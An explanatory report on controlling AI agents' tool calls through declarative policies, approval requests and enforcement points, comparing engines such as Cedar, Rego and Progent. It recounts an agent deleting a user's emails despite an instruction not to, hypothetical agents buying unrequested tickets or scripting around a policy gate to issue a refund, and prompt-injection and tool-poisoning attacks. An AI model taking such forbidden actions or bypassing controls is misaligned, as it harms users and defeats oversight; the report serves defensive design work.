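# Declarative policies and operator approval for AI agent tool use

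## What it means for an AI agent to be governable

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions to carry out a task. Besides returning text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent opens files, sends messages, edits database records, buys things and runs commands, often many steps in a row with nobody watching each one. The model triggers an action by issuing a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For instance, a call to delete an email names the delete function and gives the message's identifier.

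An agent is governable to the degree that the people responsible for it can set limits on what it does, enforce those limits, see what happens, and stop or correct it. Developers and researchers mostly pursue this with three devices: declarative policies, which are written rules outside the model that determine which tool calls may run; approval requests that pause the agent until a person answers; and records that let people follow the work and interrupt it. All three rely on there being ordinary software between a model's proposal and its effect in the world.

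### The path of a tool call

A language model produces only text. Suppose a user asks an email agent to clear out old newsletters. The software around the model, usually called the runtime or harness, sends the model the request, the conversation so far and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model's output may then contain a call to a delete function, but nothing happens to the inbox until the runtime parses the output, finds the function and runs it with the user's credentials.

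Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an open-source runtime that puts a check into this gap. It turns each proposal into a record with an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments, the function they refer to and some metadata. A decision function $D$ then settles what happens to the call:

$$d = D(t, a, s, P), \qquad d \in \{\text{allow}, \text{prompt}, \text{deny}\}$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ the arguments of the call, $s$ the current state of the runtime, $P$ the permission policy in force and $d$ the resulting decision. The runtime logs the decision before it runs anything. "Allow" lets the call through. "Prompt" sends a question to the application running the agent, and the call goes ahead only if the answer is yes. After "deny" the function never runs, and the model receives a notice of the refusal and may then propose something else. The runtime cleans up the results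 of any calls that ran and adds them to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a set number of rounds.

The enforcement point is where the software holds the call. It has to work while the agent is running, because developers cannot check the agent's behaviour in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent is non-deterministic, so there is no single behaviour to verify.

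Many tools run on other companies' servers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes two MCP requests. An application uses one to list the tools a server offers and the other to invoke a tool. New tools can therefore appear in the middle of a task, and no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description match its effects. A proxy (a program that relays messages between agent and server) can see both requests and hold a call. MCP does not supply this check, as Microsoft notes in a 2026 post introducing its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source product that adds one.

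### An instruction is not a limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that an agent had deleted her email against her orders. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. She had told it to look at the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to," according to posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and, by her account, triggered compaction, in which the agent software replaces older material with a shorter version because the session has exceeded the amount of text the model can take in at once. Yue concluded that the shorter version had lost her instruction. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages. She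 ordered it to stop from her phone, but that had no effect, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

The news coverage relies on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and the cause is her inference. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and was unsure whether she had missed one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told her that a plain "stop" message would have halted the program. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had broken it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compaction had erased the rule. The reply is weak evidence either way, because Yue had just restated the rule in her question and because an agent's explanations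 after the fact are likely to be confabulated, as *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns.

Whichever account is right, the rule existed only as a sentence in the model's input, while the delete function stayed available. If the runtime had held every deletion until Yue approved it, the messages would have stayed in place even if compaction had removed the sentence. The agent also replied that it had written the rule into a memory file. Such a file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware notes, but it is still text for the model to interpret, so this fix makes the instruction more durable without enforcing it.

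Yue's agent went wrong without an attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or tool result. The model receives this text alongside the user's request and may follow the planted instructions. In a variant called tool poisoning, the instructions are in a tool's description. Microsoft tested written safety instructions without other safeguards, using 60 prompts, 45 of which were attacks. The violation rate was 26.67%, which the company describes as more than one in four adversarial scenarios (if so, 12 of the 45). I would put little weight on the exact figure, because this was a small internal test by a company with a toolkit to promote, but even a handful of successes is enough to show that an attacker can get past the instructions.

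Two principles from computer security follow from treating the model as an unreliable component. Least privilege means granting only the access the task requires, so an agent that suggests deletions should be able to read mail but not delete it. Failing closed means blocking a call when the check is inconclusive because the call is malformed or the tool is unknown. Jin and colleagues adopt both principles, but their published procedure still allows a valid call to a known tool if no rule matches it and the tool isn't flagged as requiring confirmation. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) illustrates the stricter setting, default deny, in which the system refuses anything that a rule does not explicitly permit.

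### Who sets the limits and who answers the question

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system, including its tools and standing instructions. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. This report uses "operator" to mean the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it, which is close to their "system deployer". Yue was both operator and user, as people who run an agent on their own machine generally are.

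In a company, the operator and the user can be different people. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* documents a feature of its software-development platform that lets an administrator set each tool to always allow, always ask or always deny. When a tool is set to "ask", the user sees the approval card. Much of what the literature calls operator approval works this way: the operator requires approval, and the user decides whether to give it. This division matters because a user knows what she wanted from the task but may not know which customer records her employer has promised not to export.

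When roles are split, it is also harder to tell who is responsible. OpenAI's white paper describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld purchasing authority, and the airline could have demanded human consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, raised the same worry about Yue's case at a trade fair in March 2026. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she complained that companies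 avoid blame by pointing to the algorithm, and that she demanded an end-to-end audit trail.

### Where the idea comes from

The underlying design is about fifty years old. Operating systems have long used access control to determine which users or programs may read or change each file. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force generalized this mechanism as the reference monitor, a component that checks every access, resists tampering, and is small enough for people to verify. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computers set out design principles including least privilege and refusal by default. Microsoft cites this precedent in arguing that mature systems do not rely on applications to behave well around sensitive resources and instead enforce boundaries through central, deterministic checks.

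The analogy is good but incomplete, because traditional access control mainly checks who is making a request. An agent usually acts with its user's own credentials, so the mail server would have treated the agent's deletions as Yue's own. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for a purpose its principal never intended. A check on an agent therefore needs to consider identity, the arguments of the call, and the task at hand, and the last two are harder to write down.

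OpenAI's 2023 paper applied these concerns to agents built on language models. Its seven practices are testing whether the system suits the task, restricting actions and requiring approval, setting cautious defaults, making activity legible, monitoring automatically, making agents traceable to a responsible party, and keeping them interruptible. These practices cover limits, enforcement, visibility and stopping, but mostly as proposals with lists of open questions, including how to keep people from approving actions without properly reviewing them.

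### Governability, alignment and reliability

An agent is governable only if someone can restrict or halt it. This is separate from alignment, which concerns what the agent tries to do, and reliability, which concerns how often it succeeds. A well-aligned, competent agent may not be governable, and a governable agent may be useless at its job. People want governability largely because they cannot count on alignment and reliability. Even small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

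Controls on tool calls limit what an agent can do directly, but the agent may still find an indirect way to reach a forbidden result. Shavit and colleagues note that an agent facing a hard-coded restriction could send a permitted email that persuades a person to perform the forbidden action.

Current authors use "governable" in several ways. The definition above is closest to *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), which describes a "governability gap", the lack of system-level mechanisms to prevent, detect and recover from misbehaviour, however well aligned the underlying model is. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on agents that act through physical machines, uses governability more narrowly to mean that every step passes through explicit runtime control, and treats auditability, recoverability and interruptibility as separate goals. I think the broader use is more helpful, since Yue's trouble was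 partly that she could watch the deletions but couldn't stop them from where she was.

Governability can also mean a property of the model itself. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model gives a detectable signal of conflict before it commits to an error. If the model gives none in a particular domain, the paper calls it "non-intervenable" there and claims that no amount of guardrails or monitoring will catch the mistake. This goes too far for tool calls, because a rule against deleting email blocks the deletion whether or not the model shows signs of conflict. The claim is much more convincing for errors inside permitted actions, such as a wrong figure in a report that the agent is allowed to send, because a permission check only tests whether the action is allowed.

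*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) instead examines which agents suit collective governance by a community of stakeholders. Personal assistants are a poor fit because they serve one person, so an email agent like Yue's would score poorly however good its controls were. Who should hold authority is a political question that enforcement mechanisms cannot settle. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), which treats control over an AI system's effects separately from control over its words, states explicitly that a mechanism for enforcing a policy does not establish whether the policy is right.

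### What control costs

The main objection is that limits and pauses take away what people want agents for. OpenAI's 2023 paper conceded that restrictions make agents less useful and that deployers must weigh restrictions against usefulness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that even where oversight works, its burden can undermine the autonomy that is the reason to deploy an agent. It also doubts that people can effectively oversee systems that act at superhuman speed and scale. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that no enterprise will deploy a governance system its staff cannot operate, however correct it is.

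The strength of this objection depends on which burden it refers to. The automatic check adds little delay. Microsoft reports less than a millisecond per call for typical rule sets, in its own measurements. Some policy layers also raise performance. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) tested IBM's policy system on IBM's own agent. With the model GPT-4.1, success rose from 70% to 96% on 27 customer-care tasks and from 28.5% to 66.2% on 26 back-office tasks, though the model had more text to process. These gains do little to answer the objection, because success rates leave out the time a person spends answering approval requests. The improvements that the IBM team traces to particular policies also came mostly from better guidance, which told the agent which questions to decline, which unreliable data sources to avoid and which steps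 to follow.

Getting human approval is probably the part that takes the most effort, and the amount depends on how much each request covers. Yue's agent removed hundreds of messages. Asking her about each one would have interrupted her hundreds of times, and her attention would likely have faded. She had asked for something closer to a single request covering the whole list. That would have required one careful reading, but any mistake she missed would have gone through with the rest.

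## How a declarative policy decides on a tool call

Software can enforce a rule such as "hold every deletion until Yue approves it" only if the rule is written in a form a program can evaluate. A declarative policy states rules in that form, and a program called the policy engine compares each proposed tool call with them and returns a decision.

A rule has up to five parts: who is acting, which tool the call names, conditions on the arguments, conditions on the state of the system, and the outcome if everything matches. In the Agentao runtime, Jin and colleagues write a rule as

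$$r = \langle q_n, q_a, q_s, o \rangle$$

where $q_n$ tests the tool's name, $q_a$ the arguments and $q_s$ the runtime state, and $o$ is allow, prompt or deny. The rule matches when all three tests are true. The formula has no separate place for who is acting, so an operator who wants different limits for different agents would have to put the agent's identity into the runtime state.

### A refund policy

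Suppose a shop deploys a customer-service agent that may look up orders. It may refund up to 50 dollars on its own, needs approval for refunds above 50 and up to 500 dollars, and may not refund more than 500. It may not send email to addresses outside the company. The engine denies anything that no rule covers. "Ask" below means the same as Agentao's "prompt".

| Proposed call | Matching rule | Decision |
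|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1182 | Order lookup | Allow |
| Refund 30 dollars | Refunds up to 50 | Allow |
| Refund 120 dollars | Refunds from 50 to 500 | Ask |
| Refund 900 dollars | Refunds above 500 | Deny |
| Email an outside address | Outside email | Deny |
| Delete a customer record | None | Deny by default |

The runtime holds the 120-dollar refund until a supervisor answers. It denies the 900-dollar refund without asking anyone, because a denial is final. The default would already block the outside email, but the explicit rule keeps such email blocked if someone later adds a broad rule allowing email. Because no rule allows email to colleagues, the default blocks that too, which the shop may not have intended.

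A condition that tests an argument is only as reliable as that argument. The refund amount is safe to test because the payment function will pay out the same number that the engine checked. In a support-ticket example from Jin and colleagues, the runtime lets the agent send a reply only if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. The model fills in that argument, so a model following a planted instruction can write 0.95. A better condition would test something the runtime looks up itself, such as whether the order belongs to the customer in the conversation.

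### When several rules match

A refund of exactly 50 dollars falls under both "up to 50" and "from 50 to 500". When rules conflict, deny usually overrides ask and ask overrides allow, so this refund goes to the supervisor.

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, define this precedence formally for a system that checks enterprise agents' actions, with "review" as the name for asking a person:

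$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \text{deny} & \text{if any matching rule denies} \\ \text{review} & \text{otherwise, if } U(x) = 1 \\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the proposed action with its context, and $U(x)$ equals 1 if a matching rule calls for review, if evidence that a rule requires is missing, or if no rule matches. The order of the rules cannot change the decision, because a matching denial applies wherever it appears in the list. Adding permissions can never undo a denial. Someone can therefore add a rule to a long policy without rereading the whole file to see what it might disable.

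Unlike the refund policy, VeriWeave Govern sends unmatched actions to a person, so the supervisor would decide whether to delete the customer record. A legitimate action that nobody foresaw can still go ahead, but the supervisor has to answer one more question for every tool the policy's writers forgot.

Other engines rank rules by numeric priority. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the Agent Governance Toolkit, sorts rules from highest to lowest priority and by default applies the first one that matches. Policy writers can therefore make an exception to a general ban by giving the exception a higher priority, but they can also do this by accident. If the shop adds "allow refunds for premium customers" at priority 300 and the 500-dollar ceiling has priority 200, a premium customer's 900-dollar refund goes through. The specification also requires engines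 to support a strategy in which any denial wins, which would block that refund, but the operator has to choose it.

### Defaults and missing information

Products differ in how they treat a call that no rule covers. Microsoft's specification allows it unless the policy writer changes the default. The example policy in *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, Microsoft's tutorial for the same toolkit, also allows it. That policy requires approval for money transfers and account closures and bans deletions, but an agent could freely use a tool named "purge". Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules, refuses every request that no rule permits (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

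Default allow is easier to introduce because an operator can add a policy engine to a working agent without breaking anything, then forbid the worst actions one at a time. I think it is a poor choice for an agent whose tools can change during a task, because the operator would have to foresee every harmful tool, while default deny only requires listing the useful ones.

Information can also be missing from the call itself. Suppose the agent requests a refund without giving an amount, and the payment tool treats this as a full refund. Under Microsoft's specification, a condition on a missing field counts as false, so none of the three refund limits matches and the default applies. If the default is to allow, the customer gets the whole price back.

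When a refund call omits the amount, Cedar's decision depends on how the policy author wrote the limit. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any rule whose evaluation produces an error, and reading an absent amount is an error. If the only relevant rule permits refunds below 50 dollars, the engine ignores it and refuses the call because no other rule permits it. But if one rule permits all refunds and another forbids those above 500 dollars, the engine ignores the prohibition and allows the refund. Limits are therefore safer inside the permission than in a separate prohibition. Cedar's validator catches this mistake in advance if the policy author has supplied a description of the data that marks the amount as optional.

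The engine may fail too. Microsoft's draft requires a denial whenever an error occurs while contacting an outside policy engine. But under another instruction in the draft, the evaluator skips engines that report errors and applies the default action if all of them do. If the default is to allow, this second instruction would permit the call when every engine fails. An operator would need to test which instruction a given version follows.

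### Rules from several sources

A company, a team and an individual user may each set rules for the same agent, so someone has to decide which rules take precedence. Agentao checks its sources in a fixed order: built-in bans on unsafe actions, the read-only restriction if the agent is in that mode, bans for the current run, the host application's rules, presets for the chosen mode, and finally the tool's own setting. The first host rule that matches applies. The shop could reproduce the refund policy's default deny by ending its list with a rule that denies everything, but then the engine would never reach the presets.

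Microsoft's draft specification collects rules from nested folders. A rule in a subfolder cannot replace a denial of the same name from a folder above it, even with a higher priority. This protection seems weaker than intended. As the draft describes the merge, a subfolder could add a higher-priority allow rule under a new name, and the engine would reach that rule first. Under another passage, however, any denial blocks the action, so the draft seems inconsistent. A subfolder can also turn off inheritance, which drops the company's rules entirely.

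In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each party writes a layer of rules, and the layers are ranked. The engine consults a lower layer only if no rule above it matches, so a lower layer can neither undo a company's ban nor tighten its permission. If the top layer allows refunds up to 50 dollars, a team's rule against refunds to accounts flagged for fraud has no effect on refunds within that limit. In Cedar the team's ban would apply, because a prohibition from any source overrides every permission. The Progent paper also states that the combined layers allow nothing beyond what the top layer allows, but its algorithm guarantees this only for calls that the top layer explicitly bans. A call that matches no rule in the top layer passes to a lower layer, which may permit it.

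### What the languages can express

All of the languages can forbid a 900-dollar refund, but some express the rest of the policy more naturally than others.

| Language | What a condition can use | Possible outcomes | Difficulty with the refund policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's YAML rules (draft) | One field per rule | Allow, deny, allow and log | No "ask"; allows by default |
| Cedar | Identity, action, resource, context | Permit, forbid | No "ask" |
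| Rego | Any data given to the engine | Whatever the author defines | Author must write the default and the precedence |
| AgentSpec | Whatever a Python function can compute | Ask the user, stop, run a set action, have the model re-examine its plan | No default deny |
| Progent | The call's arguments | Allow, or forbid with a fallback | No conditions on identity or state |

Microsoft's format, written in the plain-text notation YAML, is the easiest to read and the most limited. Each rule tests a single field, so a rule cannot require both that the tool is the refund tool and that the amount exceeds 500. The policy writer can test the amount alone, which would also match a purchase order whose "amount" field exceeds 500, or have the runtime supply a separate field for refund amounts. The tutorial uses a different format in which a rule can require approval and name the approvers.

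A Cedar rule names a principal (whoever is acting), an action and a resource, and may add conditions. The refund limits could look like this:

```
permit(principal in Team::"support-agents",
       action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 50 };

permit(principal in Team::"support-agents",
       action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 && context.approved };

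forbid(principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the runtime has to work out when to ask for approval. It could submit the 120-dollar refund with "approved" set to false, receive a denial, and submit it again with "approved" set to true. If Cedar allows the second submission, approval would be enough, and the runtime sends the supervisor a request. The policy author also has to write "less than 50" in the first rule, because Cedar has no "ask" outcome that would override "allow" for a refund of exactly 50 dollars.

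Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used general-purpose policy engine, and descends from the logic-programming language Datalog. A Rego policy can return any structured value, including "ask" with a list of approvers, but the policy's author has to define what happens when rules conflict or none applies. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, measured Cedar as 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications, though the difference hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

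*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a user tells an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is not a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. If the user refuses, the whole task ends. The rule takes only a few lines, but the difficult part is writing the Python function that checks who counts as family. AgentSpec acts only when a rule fires, so it would allow the unlisted deletion. A rule author could approximate default deny with a rule that fires before every action and stops any tool missing from a list.

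Progent usually returns an error message instead, so that the agent can try something else. It handles "ask" as a fallback. For example, a rule forbids refunds from 50 to 500 dollars and passes the decision to the user when it blocks one. A rule's conditions cannot refer to anything outside the call, such as the price of the order, so Progent rewrites the policy as the agent learns more. After a lookup shows that order 1182 cost 30 dollars, a new rule could restrict refunds to that order and amount.

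### Duties, exceptions and delegation

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* argues that even well-designed lists of permissions and prohibitions miss much of what organisations need. Deontic logic is the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. The paper's prototype, AgenticRei, adds obligations that follow from a permitted action, dispensations that waive an obligation, and meta-policies that rank particular rules.

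In one worked example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment unless a named treasury authority approves it. The payment then creates a duty to file a report with the US financial-crimes agency within 15 days, unless the recipient belongs to an exempt class. The paper's claim that current production engines mostly cannot express such policies is partly right.

The AgenticRei paper is most convincing on obligations. A Cedar decision can't include an obligation such as "yes, and notify the finance team by tomorrow". Rego can return one as data, but other software has to act on it. AgenticRei works in a similar way. Its engine returns the duty, the surrounding software adds the duty's text to the tool result for the agent to act on, and a separate component tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if it passes. The added text is an instruction like Yue's and has the same weakness,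 so the real gain is the deadline tracking. The paper acknowledges that fulfilment depends on the agent's behaviour and that what should count as proof of it remains unsettled. For a simple notice, the runtime could send it directly as soon as the refund goes through.

The paper overstates its case on exceptions. Its example bans the export of regulated data unless the agent holds a credential from a specific compliance authority. A Cedar author can write that exception into the ban with an "unless" clause. But Cedar does not let a separate permission override a ban, so whoever grants the exception needs the right to edit the ban. This is a limitation in a company where legal, security and product teams own different rules, though it also means a reader can find all the exceptions to a ban in one place.

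The paper also argues that people writing policies in Rego or Cedar must list every type of protected health record by hand, while AgenticRei can infer that a treatment plan is a kind of health record. But Cedar already supports hierarchies. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a user shares a to-do list with a team of interns. The application makes the interns a subgroup of the list's readers, and every intern gains access without a rule change. Health records could be grouped under a common parent in the same way, and Rego can use a table of subtypes that the operator supplies. AgenticRei's logic can draw richer inferences than either, but the published example needs only subtypes. In all three systems, someone still has to classify each new kind of record.

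Delegation is the weakest part of the argument. The paper proposes that a subordinate authority should be able to add rules without overriding those above it, but it lists a formal protocol for this as an open problem. Cedar's overriding bans and Progent's layers already support some of this kind of delegation.

### What a solver can prove

Cutler and colleagues describe a tension between how much a policy language can express and how precisely tools can analyse it. Cedar leaves out general loops and similar constructs so that software can translate any valid policy into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true or shows that none exist. The deontic paper says its language has no comparable check before deployment.

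For the refund policy, the operator might ask whether any arguments $a$ get a refund past the ceiling:

$$\exists\, a:\; a.\text{amount} > 500 \;\wedge\; D(\text{refund}, a, s, P) \neq \text{deny}$$

If the solver finds no solution for any state $s$, the ceiling holds for every possible amount, whereas a test with 900 dollars covers only that amount. Solvers also find cases that policy authors overlook. If asked for a refund that runs without approval and lies outside the range from 0 to 50 dollars, a solver would find that the Cedar rules above allow a refund of minus one dollar. Depending on the payment tool, a negative refund may charge the customer.

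A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. Cutler and colleagues describe a rewrite of a rule that was supposed to stop interns from creating to-do lists. The solver produced a specific intern who, under the new version, could no longer see his own lists. In their tests such questions took 75 milliseconds on average to translate and solve. Progent uses the same technique while the agent is running. Writing $A(P)$ for the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a proposed replacement $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

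$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Restricting refunds to order 1182 passes this test. Adding permission to send outside email fails it, so the change has to wait for approval. But Progent can be set to approve such expansions automatically, in which case the proof provides very little protection.

These proofs concern only the rules as written. If the author entered limits in cents and the payment tool expects dollars, the solver will confirm a ceiling of 50,000 dollars. It cannot check whether the database links the order to the right customer or whether 50 dollars is a sensible limit. It would also accept twenty refunds of 49 dollars, because each call is within the rules and limiting the total requires a record of earlier calls. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. *Extending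 the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that writing Progent policies by hand remains error-prone, even with the tools that check them for type errors and overlapping conditions.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues provide some evidence that a consistent policy can still differ from human judgement. On 60,000 synthetic cases, their engine made the expected decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped. They then tested 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people labelled these independently, without seeing the systems' answers, and agreed on every case. The rule-based engines were more cautious than the annotators. Even the engine with proofs that denials always override permissions and that missing evidence never makes a decision more permissive held back actions that both annotators would have allowed. A language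 model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the human answers, but the set is small, and closer agreement on average doesn't make a model safe against an attacker.

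## Where a policy is enforced and what enforcement achieves

A solver can prove that the refund policy never permits a refund above 500 dollars, but the proof covers only refunds that reach the policy engine. Suppose the shop's agent can also run shell commands, and the key for the payment service is stored in a file on the same machine. An agent misled by a planted instruction could write a short script that sends a 900-dollar refund straight to the payment service. The script could succeed or fail depending on where the shop has put its enforcement point.

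### Four places to hold a call

One option is a hook, which is outside code that the agent framework runs before each tool call. The framework is the library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses such hooks, including LangChain's callback handlers and Google ADK's plugin system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. A hook can use any information the framework holds, including the user's request and earlier calls. But when the agent runs the refund script, the tool call contains only a command such as `python fix.py`, which doesn't mention a refund. The hook also usually runs in the same process as the agent's code, so a bug or malicious code there could disable it.

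A hook can fail silently. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that a developer may install the toolkit but forget to load any policy files. Every call then passes, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". The toolkit does deny a call if an error occurs while the engine is evaluating a rule.

A proxy or gateway is a separate program between the agent and the tool servers. Shi and colleagues built Progent directly into agents made with LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. For OpenHands, a ready-made coding agent, they ran it as a proxy and only changed the addresses to which the agent sent its model and MCP traffic. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in each case, but every attack targeted tools on MCP servers, so the evaluation did not cover ways around the proxy. The refund script would bypass it because it contacts the payment service directly.

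A company's security team can run one gateway for many agents without changing their code. However, the gateway receives the tool's name, the arguments and usually the caller's identity, but not the conversation unless someone sends it. If the gateway goes down, work stops because the agents can't reach the tools behind it. This is the safe way to fail as long as the agents have no other route to those tools.

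An operating-system sandbox limits which files a process can open and which machines it can contact. These limits also apply to every program the agent starts, so a sandbox that allows connections only to the gateway would stop the refund script. But a sandbox cannot replace the policy, because once it allows a connection to the payment service, it cannot distinguish a 30-dollar refund from a 900-dollar one.

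Last, the service being called enforces its own permissions by checking the credentials on every request, whichever route the request took. If the shop's key permits refunds only up to 500 dollars, the script fails. But an operator can set only the limits that the service's makers built, and the service has no information about the agent's task. Credentials can also outlast the task that needed them. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that receives an email token for one job and still holds it during the next. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second job also gets access to the email.

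| Enforcement point | Information available | What can run around it | Usual administrator | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework hook | Call, conversation, earlier calls | Scripts and direct network requests | Agent's developers | Agent may run unchecked |
| Gateway | Call, caller's identity | Anything not sent through the gateway | Security or platform team | Tools behind it become unreachable |
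| Sandbox | Files, processes, connections | Harmful use of a permitted connection | Whoever runs the machine | Agent gets the host account's access |
| Service permissions | Credential, request, the service's own data | Harmful use of a permission the credential includes | Service's owner | No later check remains |

Each of these controls can cover gaps in the others. The shop could run the agent in a sandbox whose only exit is the gateway, and keep the payment key in the gateway instead of on the agent's machine. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes part of this arrangement for Amazon's gateway. Custom code there swaps the caller's token for credentials limited to one customer organisation. If the service accepts only those credentials, a script that steals the agent's own token can't use it to call the service directly.

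### What a fixed rule guarantees

A policy engine gives the same decision whenever it receives the same call, facts and policy, because it applies fixed tests and does no sampling. A model's response to a written rule can change with the phrasing of the request, the length of the conversation or text that an attacker has planted. Planted text may change which call the model proposes, but the engine will still reject a value of 900 if the policy requires a value below 500.

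The limits of this guarantee are easier to see if the decision formula from the Agentao runtime separates the facts from the situation they describe:

$$d = D(t, a, f(w), P)$$

Here $w$ is the actual situation and $f$ is the code that collects facts about it for the engine. $D$ is deterministic, but an operator cannot infer from this whether $f$ is accurate or what happens to calls that never reach $D$.

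Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for attaching policies to agents, relies on the application running the agent to keep track of the agent's earlier actions. Microsoft explains that the engine runs each check independently, using only the snapshot that the application passes in. If a policy bans outside email once the agent has read a confidential file, the application has to record that the file was read and include this in every later snapshot. If it doesn't, the engine will allow the email every time.

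According to HKU SPACE, Amazon's gateway runs the custom code first, and Cedar then evaluates the modified request. This is useful because the code could look up who owns an order before Cedar checks the refund. But if a bug in the lookup returns the wrong owner, Cedar will apply the rule correctly to false information.

Some systems use a language model to supply some of the facts on which a policy decision depends. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement layer that reduces each proposed call to a set of records with a few possible values. Software reads some of these values directly from the call or the history. For others, such as whether an argument came from untrusted content, a language model picks a value from a fixed list. The layer then applies fixed rules to the records to reach a decision. A planted instruction has less influence than it would if the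 model made the whole decision, but the same call can still get a different decision if the model labels it differently. Enforcement therefore relies on a model to recognise where data came from, although, as *ActGov* accurately claims, it does not rely on the agent's model to recognise malicious instructions.

### The same rule as text and as a gate

Few experiments compare a rule stated in the prompt with the same rule enforced outside the model. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing any record, and the study counted the tasks in which the agent broke this rule.

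The rule was first put into skill files, which are written instructions added to the prompt. With Claude Haiku-4.5, this reduced the share of tasks with an unauthorised change from 41.7% to 15.6%, but task completion also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. Where a model already complied nearly always, the skill files made no significant difference.

The team also built a state machine that moves the agent through phases such as verification and execution and offers only certain tools in each. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, it did not improve compliance: 4.4% of tasks had an unauthorised change, against 4.3% for the plain agent. Completion fell from 46.2% to 20.0%. Although the state machine was deterministic code outside the model, it still failed because it relied on the phase it had assigned to the agent, and when that phase was wrong, the unauthorised change went through.

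The final version kept the plain agent and added one rule at the tool call, which held every change until the verification call had succeeded. None of the 467 attempted changes ran before then. The completion rate was 49.0%, statistically indistinguishable from the plain agent's, while the cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents.

The zero violation rate follows from how the gate works, so the more informative result is that completion held up. That result is narrow because Lim and colleagues ran the gate once, on one model, with all the documents it needed already in its prompt, and the plain agent had broken the rule in only about four of 93 tasks. On Haiku, the gate would have had to intervene far more often, and completion might have fallen more. The violation rates are also less reliable than they look, since Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks with one model playing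 the customer and 10.4% with another.

Microsoft reported a 26.67% violation rate for written instructions on 60 prompts, but published it without a rate for the same prompts under enforced rules, so the result doesn't show how enforcement changes the rate.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

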